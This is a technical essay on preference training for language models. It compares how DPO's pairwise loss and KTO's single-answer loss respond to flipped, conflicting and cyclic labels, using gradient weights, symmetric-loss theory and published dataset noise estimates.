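# Noisy, Conflicting and Intransitive Labels in Preference Training: Binary Losses such as KTO against Pairwise Losses such as DPO

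## How models learn from pairs and from single labels, and how labels go wrong

Preference training adjusts a language model according to judgements about the quality of its answers. It comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good example answers. The judgements come from paid annotators, users or another language model, and some of them are wrong.

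Two common methods use these judgements in different forms. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer in each pair marked. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) proposed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers, each labelled good or bad.

Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" Answer A is "About ten minutes" and answer B is "About three minutes". An annotator reads both and picks A. DPO can train on that choice directly, whereas KTO needs a separate judgment of either answer on its own.

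### Pairs: the Bradley-Terry model and DPO

To learn from the annotator's choice, DPO needs an assumption about how hidden quality produces visible choices. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The model gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden reward R(x, y), and sets the chance that an annotator prefers A to B at

P(A beats B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)).

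The logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns any number into a probability. When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities. Under this model, the worse answer sometimes wins even when every annotator is careful.

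Before DPO, developers typically fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards answers with a high reward. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), involves two versions of the language model. The policy, π, is the model in training. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. A large β makes movement expensive. The best policy under this objective has a known form:

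π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The Z(x) term is the same in both rewards, so it cancels. The remaining expression depends only on the probabilities that the two models assign to the two answers, which are easy to compute. Training therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

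The logarithm in that equation is the implied reward of an answer, r(y) = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. An implied reward of 0 means that training has left the answer's probability where it was, and an implied reward of 1 means that the answer has become about 2.7 times as likely. (Rafailov and colleagues fold β into this quantity. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it outside, which makes the two losses easier to compare.) With A as the better answer and B as the worse, the scaled margin is

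u = β(r(A) − r(B)),

and the DPO loss for the pair, the number that training tries to lower, is

−log σ(u).

At the start, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so u is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then makes A about 20 times as likely (r = 3) and B about 150 times less likely (r = −5). With β at 0.1, u is now 0.8 and the loss has fallen to 0.37. Each update pushes the log-probability of A up and the log-probability of B down, with the same weight on both. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two r values, it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor.

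### Single answers: KTO and its reference point

KTO has no second answer to compare with and needs a baseline from somewhere else. Ethayarajh and colleagues took the idea from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO calls its baseline the reference point too, z0, and judges an answer by r − z0. The value of an answer is

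v = λ_D σ(β(r − z0)) if its label is desirable,

v = λ_U σ(β(z0 − r)) if its label is undesirable.

The loss is λ_D − v for a desirable example and λ_U − v for an undesirable one, averaged over all examples. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of example counts. Both are 1 by default, which keeps the loss on each example between 0 and 1. When one kind is scarce, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the total weight of the desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable, λ_U stays at 1 and λ_D is set between 10 and 15. The constant β sets how quickly the value levels off as r moves away from z0, and in practice it limits drift from the reference policy much as it does in DPO.

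In theory, z0 is the average implied reward of the answers that the policy itself would write, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Generating those answers during training would be slow, so KTO uses an estimate from the examples already in memory. Training handles examples in small groups called microbatches. Within a microbatch of m examples, the method joins the first prompt to the second answer, the second prompt to the third answer and so on, and the last prompt to the first answer. The egg question might end up with a reply about train tickets. The method then computes the implied reward of each mismatched answer, takes the average, and replaces it with zero if it is negative:

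z0 = max(0, (1/m) Σ log[π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)]),

where y′ is the mismatched answer for prompt x. All the examples in the microbatch share the result. The method therefore needs at least two examples per microbatch and one additional pass through the model.

The estimate uses mismatched prompts and answers because the answers in a preference dataset were usually chosen for being notably good or bad, which makes their implied rewards on their own prompts unusually large in one direction or the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is still biased. The floor at zero pushes it up but reduces its variance. The estimate can also be too low, because a policy may learn to avoid bad answers after any prompt. If the model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable answers, the estimate soon approaches zero and developers can set z0 to 0. In other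 cases, the reference point seems worth computing. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, removing it lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 4.0 points, and the score on the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard by 3.6.

The training software treats z0 as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, and differentiates only the implied reward of the labelled answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues give stability as the reason. If gradients passed through z0, the optimiser could reduce the loss on a desirable answer by making the mismatched answers less likely, which would teach the model nothing about boiling eggs. The reference point still changes from one step to the next as the policy changes. If a policy raised the probability of desirable answers by drifting far from the reference policy in general, z0 would rise as well and the policy would gain little.

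This example uses the earlier numbers, with z0 and both weights set to 1. Answer A is desirable and has r = 3, so its value is σ(0.2) and its loss is 0.45. Answer B is undesirable and has r = −5, so its value is σ(0.6) and its loss is 0.35. Both losses started at 0.5.

Most public datasets hold pairs, so anyone who wants to compare the two methods on the same data has to split the pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues turned each record "A is better than B" into two records, "A is desirable" and "B is undesirable", so n pairs became 2n single examples with nothing linking the two halves of a pair. They call the assumption behind this naive, since the better of two answers may still be poor. They also ran a variant that keeps only one answer for each prompt, which removes the pairing and at least half of the data.

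### Four ways a label can go wrong

The simplest fault is a random flip, as when an annotator means to choose the ten-minute answer but clicks on the three-minute one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the standard definition in *ROPO*, a method for training on noisy pairs. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, the flip rate, whatever the prompt and the answers. These flips add to the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model.

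A flip rate means little unless we know whether it refers to pairs or single answers. Pairs need only one rate, because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. Single answers can have two different rates, one for good answers labelled bad and one for bad answers labelled good. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models with unequal rates such as 10% and 20%. When a flipped pair is split into single labels for KTO, both labels are wrong.

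Real labeling mistakes are probably concentrated on close or difficult cases. Annotators seldom confuse ten minutes with three, but they may well choose wrongly between two long explanations of why a yolk sets when one contains a small chemical error. Pan and colleagues call this pattern instance-dependent noise, and expect more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The Bradley-Terry model covers part of it, since under that model the worse answer wins 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and only 5% when the gap is 3. It does not cover difficult questions that systematically mislead an annotator. In the extreme case, a pair has no right label. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), a variant of DPO that tries to repair labels during training, therefore treats each pair as clean, flipped or tied, where a tie means that the two answers are too similar in quality for either direction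 to be informative.

Preferences can contradict each other without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose that 60 out of 100 annotators prefer "About ten minutes" because it is short, and 40 prefer a longer answer that explains how to tell when the yolk is firm. The dataset then contains opposite judgements of the same two answers. The Bradley-Terry model can fit this pair by itself, because a reward gap of about 0.41 produces a 60–40 split. It can have trouble fitting many such pairs together, because it assumes one reward function for everybody. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, lists differences between annotators among the ways in which real data violate the model.

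Cyclic preferences are majority judgements that form a loop. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, even though each annotator is consistent. No set of rewards can reproduce this, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. Raheja and Pochhi trace such loops to comparisons decided by different attributes, for example accuracy in one and brevity in another.

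This last fault is intransitivity in the strict sense. Ethayarajh and colleagues use the word more loosely. They conclude that KTO handles intransitive feedback better, but they base this on a theorem about contradictory preferences between two answers, with no loop.

### How common faulty labels are

Estimates of the noise in preference data range from under 2% to almost half, mostly because researchers count different things. Liang and colleagues cite earlier studies that put it at 20 to 40%, for both human annotators and language-model judges. They count ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones, so the range is a poor guide to how often an annotator is plainly wrong.

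Pan and colleagues applied Cleanlab to five public datasets. Cleanlab is an open-source library that flags examples whose label conflicts with a classifier's prediction.

| Dataset | Who judged | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | people | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 321,600 | 38.97% |
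| SHP | people | 355,456 | 47.77% |

HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and SHP (replies on the forum Reddit), in the bottom two rows, consist of comparisons, while the other three datasets have scores for individual answers. Pan and colleagues use reward models that assess one answer at a time, without the answer it was compared with, so they may flag a decent answer as mislabelled when it lost to an excellent one. This alone could explain some of the gap between the two groups, so the bottom two rows don't prove that people mislabelled two fifths or more of the data.

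UltraFeedback's preference labels derive from scores that GPT-4 gave to each answer. Cho and colleagues ran an independent reward model on 8,000 pairs that they had held out of training, and it disagreed with the recorded preference on 22.9% of them. That is nearly four times the share that Cleanlab flagged, though Cleanlab's figure is for single answers rather than pairs. The 22.9% measures disagreement between two automatic judges. Either judge may be wrong on a given pair, and when two answers are nearly tied, there may be no correct preference.

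Disagreement between people can be even larger. Cho and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judge the same pair, and sorted 10,461 of its pairs by how far the annotators agreed. The annotators were unanimous on 4,413 pairs (42%) and divided on 4,774 (46%), and a majority called the remaining 1,274 (12%) ties. If these proportions are even roughly typical, a dataset that keeps one verdict per pair leaves out much of the disagreement.

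People don't always agree with themselves, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) counts a person's ratings of two similar prompts as inconsistent when the scores differ by 15 points or more. The median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of such pairs in PRISM, a collection of human ratings, and on roughly a third in a second collection, PluriHarms. Some of those differences may have been justified, since the prompts were similar but not identical.

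So the public datasets that researchers use to compare DPO and KTO probably contain many disputed labels and an unknown number of wrong ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO matches or beats DPO on such data partly because it ignores examples that contradict what the policy already implies. But the two methods differ in two ways. DPO compares an answer with its rival, while KTO compares it with z0, and the DPO loss has no upper limit, while the KTO loss levels off. Does KTO tolerate these four faults better than DPO, and if so, is that because it doesn't use pairs or because of the shape of its loss curve?

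## How strongly one wrong label pulls on each loss

Both methods learn by gradient descent. Each example shifts the model's parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss on that example, so a wrong label shifts them the wrong way. The size of the shift depends on how poorly the policy already fits the label, and this dependence differs sharply between the two losses.

### The two gradient weights

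For a pair whose label puts A above B, the DPO loss is −log σ(u), and its slope with respect to u is −σ(−u). The parameters affect u only through the log-probabilities of the two answers. The gradient for the pair is therefore

∇ loss = −β σ(−u) [∇ log π(A|x) − ∇ log π(B|x)].

The bracket sets the direction of the update, which raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, and σ(−u) is the weight of the pair. The weight starts at 0.5, falls towards 0 as the policy shifts in the labelled direction, and rises towards 1 as it shifts the other way.

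For KTO, let z = r − z0. The loss on a desirable answer is λ_D(1 − σ(βz)), and the slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ). Training holds z0 fixed while it computes the gradient, which gives

∇ loss = −β λ_D σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)) ∇ log π(y|x).

The formula for an undesirable answer has a plus sign instead of the minus, and λ_U instead of λ_D. With both λ at 1, the weight of an answer is σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), which peaks at 0.25 when z is 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides.

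The table compares the weights as the model's disagreement with the label grows. The scaled value is u for DPO and βz for a desirable answer in KTO. For an undesirable answer it is −βz, because a high implied reward then means the model disagrees with the label.

| Scaled value | Gap in nats at β = 0.1 | DPO weight | DPO weight if the label were reversed | KTO weight, either label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
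| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| −3 | 30 | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| −5 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The difference between 0.50 and 0.25 in the top row matters little, because optimisers such as RMSProp and AdamW divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which removes most of any constant factor. The weight of an example relative to the others in the same run matters more. A pair whose label the policy strongly contradicts ends up with twice its starting weight in DPO, whereas an answer whose label is contradicted as strongly keeps less than 3% of its starting weight in KTO.

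The last column also shows that the KTO weight doesn't depend on the label. In the earlier egg example, r is 3 for the ten-minute answer and −5 for the three-minute answer, z0 is 1 and β is 0.1. If an annotator picks the three-minute answer by mistake, the record has a scaled margin of −0.8 and a DPO weight of 0.69, compared with 0.31 for a correct record of the same pair. Splitting the mistaken record for KTO gives an undesirable ten-minute answer with a weight of 0.248 and a desirable three-minute answer with a weight of 0.229. Each answer would have the same weight if it were labeled correctly.

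So KTO reduces the answer's weight, whatever its label. In DPO, a wrong label's pull relative to a correct one's grows with the margin. At a scaled margin of 3 in favour of the correct answer, one flipped record pulls as hard as 20 correct ones, so even rare flips limit how far the margin can grow. In KTO, with equal λ, a wrong label never outweighs a correct label on the same answer. This is an advantage, though a narrower one than ignoring wrong labels would be.

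The KTO weight is σ(βz) · σ(−βz), and the second factor has the same form as the DPO weight. For an answer labeled desirable, the first factor shrinks as the policy gives that answer less probability relative to the reference model. This factor appears because the KTO loss uses σ itself where DPO uses its logarithm. A loss on single answers that used −log σ would weight them the way DPO weights pairs.

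Ethayarajh and colleagues trained such a version, replacing 1 − σ with −log σ and keeping everything else, including single answers and the reference point. After one epoch (one pass through the data) on UltraFeedback, it scored 42.5 on GSM8K and 43.2 on BIG-Bench Hard. On the same data, standard KTO scored 53.5 and 52.6, and DPO scored 40.0 and 44.1. The unpaired loss with DPO's curve therefore did about as well as DPO, which suggests that the curve accounts for most of KTO's lead on these two benchmarks. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, with no deliberately flipped labels, so we can't say how much of the effect is due to noise.

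Removing the curve from KTO's value function, so that the value is proportional to r − z0, gives every example the same weight throughout training. With this change, the score on BIG-Bench Hard fell to 6.1. The drop probably has little to do with wrong labels. With a constant weight, training keeps pushing down undesirable answers that the policy already avoids, whereas DPO and standard KTO stop doing so.

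### Proposition 4.1 and the claim that KTO ignores noise

Ethayarajh and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that an example's contribution to the KTO gradient tends to zero as its r − z0 tends to plus or minus infinity, provided that the norm of ∇ log π(y|x) stays bounded.

The condition is necessary because the contribution is the weight multiplied by ∇ log π(y|x). If the gradient grew fast enough, it would cancel the shrinking weight, and the policy may have made the answers in question extremely unlikely. The condition seems mild, however, because the weight shrinks roughly like e^(−β|z|) far from the peak, so the gradient would have to grow exponentially to cancel it. Language models compute the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of scores, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to those scores has a length of at most √2, however unlikely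 the token is.

The link between this result and noise is an interpretation. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that an answer labeled desirable may have a very negative implied reward because its label is wrong. KTO barely learns from such an answer and so avoids fitting the noise.

In robust statistics, an estimator is redescending if the influence of a bad data point falls back to zero as the point becomes more extreme. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, applied this test to DPO and four other pairwise losses. They let the implied reward of the truly better answer grow without limit while a flipped label marks it as worse, and calculated how much a small share of such pairs would move the learned parameters. All five losses fail the test, and for DPO the influence tends to a constant above zero. Fujisawa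 and colleagues propose a new pairwise loss that passes.

Their theorem doesn't cover KTO. Proposition 4.1 suggests that KTO would do well on a similar test for single answers, although the proposition is about the gradient of one example and the test is about the parameters at the end of training. The test is also lenient because it measures influence at the parameters that a model would learn from clean data. That model has already learned the right answers, while a real training run has to learn them from data that includes the wrong labels.

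### When the discount begins

At the first step, every implied reward is 0, so z0 is also 0 and every example has a weight of 0.25, the curve's maximum. KTO therefore ignores no examples at the start, and a wrong label has its maximum pull.

The weight of a wrong label drops only after other examples have taught the policy the opposite. Suppose a dataset has hundreds of questions about cooking times, mostly labeled correctly, but one record about eggs wrongly marks "About three minutes" as desirable. If training on the other questions has already made that answer much less likely, the bad record has little effect. But if nothing else in the data bears on the egg question, the policy learns the wrong time.

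*Early-learning* results from image classification give some reason to expect a model to learn the correct pattern before it fits the wrong labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves this for a linear classifier trained on two tight clusters of points, some with wrong labels. During the first stage of training, the gradient coefficients of the correctly labelled points shrink and those of the mislabelled points grow, because the classifier is learning the true division. The mislabelled points therefore pull harder as training goes on, as they would under DPO. Under KTO, they would pull less once the disagreement between model and label became strong. But the proof depends on the mislabelled points being scattered among many similar points with correct labels.

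Errors with a consistent pattern can lead KTO to discount correct labels. If annotators regularly prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the policy will learn to sound confident. KTO then discounts the correct labels on hesitant but accurate answers, because those examples contradict the policy most.

The order of the data matters too. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback, so each example contributed to only one update. Wrong labels in early batches had nearly their full weight, and only later ones could have had less.

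Even then, a large discount requires a large gap. At β = 0.1, the implied reward r has to be about 18 nats away from z0 to halve the weight, and about 36 nats away to cut it to a tenth. A fall of 30 nats makes an answer some ten trillion times less likely. Small changes per token can produce such a fall in a long answer, because r sums the changes in log-probability over all the tokens. A 200-token answer falls by 30 nats if each token becomes about 14% less likely on average, while a three-word answer would need a fall of around 10 nats per word. KTO doesn't adjust for length, so it can discount a wrong label on a long explanation much more easily than one on "About three minutes".

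All of these figures depend on β. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values of 0.01 to 0.1 for models that have already been through supervised fine-tuning on the same data. At 0.01, a scaled value of −3 corresponds to a gap of 300 nats. They recommend values up to 0.5 for reference models that are already strong, and at 0.5 the corresponding gap is only 6 nats. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy, so typical gaps probably grow as β shrinks, but it isn't clear that they grow in proportion to 1/β.

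Ethayarajh and colleagues don't report how r − z0 is distributed over the course of training, so we can't tell what share of examples KTO effectively ignores. They do say that these values tend to be much smaller in KTO than in DPO, and that this is why KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high. If the values are small, most weights stay near 0.25 and KTO rarely reduces an example's weight by much.

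DPO gives a rough indication of how large the gap between two implied rewards can get. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) counted a held-out pair as learned once its scaled margin stayed above 0.4. With their β of 0.01, the gap had to exceed 40 nats. Gaps of tens of nats clearly occur. But at a scaled value of 0.4, the KTO curve still gives a weight of 0.24, hardly below its peak.

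The reference point can also lower the weight of an example that the policy has learned nothing about. Suppose the policy has drifted so far that z0 is 20, but the probability of one correctly labelled desirable answer hasn't changed. That answer's r is 0, so at β = 0.1 its scaled value is −2 and its weight is 0.105, less than half of the maximum, even though no other example has contradicted its label.

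### Wrong labels and difficult ones

A wrong label and a correct label on a difficult question can both leave an answer with a very negative scaled value, and KTO then gives both examples the same weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO may therefore neglect examples that are hard to learn but necessary for recovering the true reward, and so underfit complex data. They conclude that DPO should do better when preferences contain little noise or intransitivity.

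How serious this is depends on whether difficult examples are worth learning from, and recent experiments disagree. Gao and colleagues trained DPO models on one half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half. Pairs with a high loss, where a trained model contradicts the label, counted as difficult. This is close to the criterion behind the KTO discount. Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, training on the difficult pairs as well as the easy ones made the results worse. Keeping only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the score of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters from 15.1% to 27.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. (The score is a win rate with an adjustment for length.)

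To test whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. The results did not improve, and they infer that label noise is not the main cause. The test is rather crude, though, because if half of those labels had been wrong, reversing all of them would have corrected one half and spoiled the other, with no net gain. The dataset was also small and had a reputation for clean labels.

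Comparing model sizes gives better evidence that many difficult labels are correct. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on 64% of the data, while one with 14 billion did best on 81%. If the extra pairs had mostly been mislabeled, the larger model would have gained little from them.

These results seem to favour a loss that discounts difficult examples, whether or not their labels are right. KTO does this, but it scored 13.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with the same Mistral model, below DPO. Gao and colleagues took both scores from an earlier comparison, so this is weak evidence about the two losses. It does suggest that the KTO weight is no substitute for removing difficult pairs before training.

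Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a preference-trained model to compute the implied reward gap for each pair, and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. They ranked pairs by the signed gap, so any pairs on which the model disagreed with the label were selected first. Across four datasets, and for both reward models and DPO, training on this 10% beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases.

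Their theoretical argument excludes pairs with negative gaps, which they consider undesirable. They point out that, among the remaining pairs, the DPO weight is largest at a gap of zero. But their ranking selects pairs with negative gaps first, and those are the pairs that a KTO-like weight would suppress.

The two studies measure difficulty differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Gao and colleagues used models trained on the same data as the final model, usually of the same size. Qi and colleagues typically used a separate model to choose the pairs. A pair that is difficult for one model can be easy for another. A KTO weight always depends on the policy in training, so Gao and colleagues' measure matches it more closely.

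Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found some value in the preferred answers of difficult pairs, but not in comparing the two answers. They called a pair difficult when the language models that rated its answers gave them similar scores. With 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, DPO did worse as the scores got closer, but the difficult pairs helped when used for supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer alone. The preferred answer may well be worth imitating even if the other is nearly as good. KTO might help here because it can learn from the preferred answer separately, but the usual way of splitting pairs still labels the other answer undesirable, which may be wrong.

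A high weight also doesn't guarantee that a model learns the example. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, cite earlier work showing that DPO seldom corrects pairs that the model ranks wrongly at the start, despite giving them a large weight. When they changed the weights in a pairwise loss, more emphasis on wrongly ranked pairs gave worse results than DPO, and slightly less emphasis gave better ones. By their formula, the better version has a weight of about 0.69 at a scaled margin of −3, compared with 0.95 for DPO and 0.045 for KTO's curve. This result supports some discount on contradicted examples, but not necessarily one as steep as KTO's.

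Work on image classifiers helps explain when a steep discount leads to underfitting. According to *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023), losses designed to resist noise can underfit even on clean data, either because the weights start tiny or because they shrink too quickly. Weights can start tiny when there are many classes. For example, a new classifier with 100 classes gives the correct one a probability of about 1%, so a weight of the form p(1 − p) is only about 0.01. KTO avoids this problem because it has just two labels and its weights start at their maximum. They can still shrink too quickly if early examples move the policy a long way before training reaches the difficult ones.

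Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more epochs to fix underfitting. A lower β widens the curve, so a difficult example keeps more of its weight at the same gap, and additional epochs give it more chances to change the model. Both changes also increase the influence of wrong labels. In their tests, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 left the GSM8K score almost unchanged (53.5 to 54.0) and lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 49.8. Raising β to 0.5, which makes the discount steeper, lowered the GSM8K score to 45.0 and the BIG-Bench Hard score to 51.8. These results don't isolate the effect of the discount, because β also limits how far the policy can drift, but they provide no evidence that a steeper discount is better.

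## What random flips do to the best achievable policy

A wrong label pushes the policy in the wrong direction during training, while correct labels push it back. With unlimited data, only their average effect matters. If annotators flip labels at random at a rate of ε, the average loss for an example is (1 − ε) times its loss under the correct label plus ε times its loss under the reversed one. The policy that minimises this average is the best a method can get from flipped labels, and it may differ from the policy that clean labels would have produced.

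### KTO keeps its direction

Take an answer that deserves the label "desirable", and set λ_D and λ_U to 1. The correct label gives a loss of 1 − σ(βz), with z = r − z0 as before. The reversed label gives 1 − σ(−βz), which equals σ(βz). The two losses add up to 1 for every value of z. A loss with this property, whose values for a label and for the opposite label always add up to the same constant, is a symmetric loss. If L is the loss under the correct label, the average under flips is

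(1 − ε)L + ε(1 − L) = (1 − 2ε)L + ε.

The ε at the end is a constant, so it has no gradient. A 20% flip rate therefore multiplies the expected gradient by 0.6, and a 40% rate multiplies it by 0.2. The direction stays the same until the rate reaches 50%, where the labels carry no information. The calculation is the same for an undesirable answer, so the average gradient over the whole dataset shrinks by the same factor. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't mention this property, but the derivation here uses only their formula.

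The analysis holds z0 fixed, which is a mild simplification because training treats z0 as a constant. The estimate of z0 also uses the answers but not their labels, so flips don't change it for a given policy. The result is the same whether the flips affect single answers or pairs that a developer later splits, because an average doesn't depend on whether errors occur together.

Flips do slow learning. They shorten the average gradient without reducing the random variation between examples, and an optimiser such as AdamW can scale the gradient back up only by scaling up that variation too. Estimating the gradient's direction as well as with clean labels takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples, where ε is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

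### DPO loses margin

The DPO losses for a pair under its two possible labels, −log σ(u) and −log σ(−u), add up to 1.39 when the scaled margin u is 0 and to 3.10 when it is 3. Because this sum grows with the margin instead of staying constant, the loss is not symmetric, and random flips change the shape of the average loss.

Suppose A is certainly better than B. With clean labels the DPO loss falls for as long as u grows, so there is no finite optimum. With flips, a large margin becomes expensive, because each reversed record then costs about as much as the margin itself. The slope of the average loss is

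−(1 − ε)σ(−u) + εσ(u),

and it reaches zero when σ(u) = 1 − ε, or u = log[(1 − ε)/ε]. Flips at 20% put the optimum at log 4, about 1.39. At 10% it is 2.20, and at 40% it is 0.41. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, give the general rule for classifiers. The optimum of the logistic loss, which DPO uses, is the log-odds of the label. The optimum of the sigmoid loss, which has KTO's curve, depends only on which label is more likely.

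The optimal DPO margin stays positive at any flip rate below 50%, so A still ranks above B, even if the labels also contain the ordinary randomness of the Bradley-Terry model. For a reward gap of 3, the optimal margin is 3 without flips and 1.22 with 20% flips. For a gap of 1, it falls from 1 to 0.57. Flips shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones, but they don't change their order.

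A margin of 1.39 is also substantial. At β = 0.1 it corresponds to 13.9 nats, so the odds of A over B are about a million times those in the reference policy. At β = 0.5 they are 16 times as high. A developer who wants a larger gap can lower β. A finite optimum may also be useful, because a loss that keeps rewarding larger margins needs training to stop before the policy drifts too far. The reduced margin is therefore a poor explanation for bad results on noisy data.

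### Why practice is worse than the average suggests

DPO settles at a margin of log 4 only if the same pair appears many times in the data, with 80% of the labels in one direction and 20% in the other. Preference datasets usually contain each pair once, with one label. If that label is wrong, the loss on the pair keeps falling however large the margin in the wrong direction becomes. Similar pairs with correct labels counteract this at first, but a large model that makes many passes through the data can memorise the flipped label as an exception.

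A symmetric loss doesn't rule out memorising wrong labels. The KTO loss on a single wrong label also keeps falling as the policy moves further in the wrong direction, and the factor of 1 − 2ε applies to an average over random flips, which a finite dataset never provides. Any protection from memorisation has to come from the shrinking weight of contradicted examples.

The effect of random flips also depends on how flexible the model is. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) shows that a model that can represent any scoring function still reaches the best possible classifier under random flips below 50%, as long as its loss is classification-calibrated. This means that the loss's optimum always picks the more likely label, which is true of both the logistic and sigmoid losses. However, very flexible models need more data.

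With less flexible models, the logistic loss can fail badly. van Rooyen and colleagues cite a 2010 theorem by Long and Servedio, which describes a dataset that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which flipping labels at any rate above zero makes the trained classifier no better than guessing. The theorem covers a large family of convex losses, including the logistic loss. The failure occurs because a linear model has to fit all its examples with a few shared parameters, and convex losses give the examples it gets most wrong the most influence over the fit. A large language model is far more flexible than a linear classifier, but it still shares parameters between prompts, so neither this theorem nor the earlier result for more flexible models applies to it directly.

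*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) analyses DPO and several related losses, and describes how performance on new pairs falls as the flip rate rises, depending on the number of samples and how the preference data are distributed.

### What symmetry guarantees

The theory of symmetric losses comes from work on classifiers with noisy labels. Its central result, proved by van Rooyen and colleagues, is that a loss ranks all candidate models in the same order with and without random flips if and only if it is symmetric. Under a symmetric loss, the best candidate on clean labels is therefore also the best on flipped ones, however limited the model is. Under the logistic loss, the best candidate can differ between clean and flipped labels.

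A symmetric loss that never goes below zero can't be convex, so gradient descent may get stuck short of the best model. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) acknowledges that this makes training harder. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also point out that the optimum of a symmetric loss doesn't indicate how likely a label is. If 51% of labels favour an answer, the sigmoid loss pushes towards the same extreme as it would at 99%. A policy trained this way can rank answers correctly, but its implied rewards don't measure how strongly people prefer one to another.

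Symmetry isn't enough to make a loss useful. Up to scale and a constant, the only convex symmetric loss is linear. The linear version of KTO was therefore symmetric, yet its score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed. A linear loss has no minimum unless the model's scores are bounded, so van Rooyen and colleagues limit their size.

The guarantee also assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped. According to *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, the sigmoid loss can tolerate flip rates that vary between examples if its curve is steep enough. In KTO, β controls this steepness, but raising β would have other effects on the language model, so this is hardly a practical fix.

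### A symmetric loss for pairs

This theory also applies to pairs of answers. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each pair as a classification problem in which the label records whether the first or the second answer is better. They keep DPO's scaled margin u but replace the logistic loss −log σ(u) with a symmetric loss, such as the sigmoid loss 1 − σ(u). They call the method Symmetric Preference Optimization, or SymPO.

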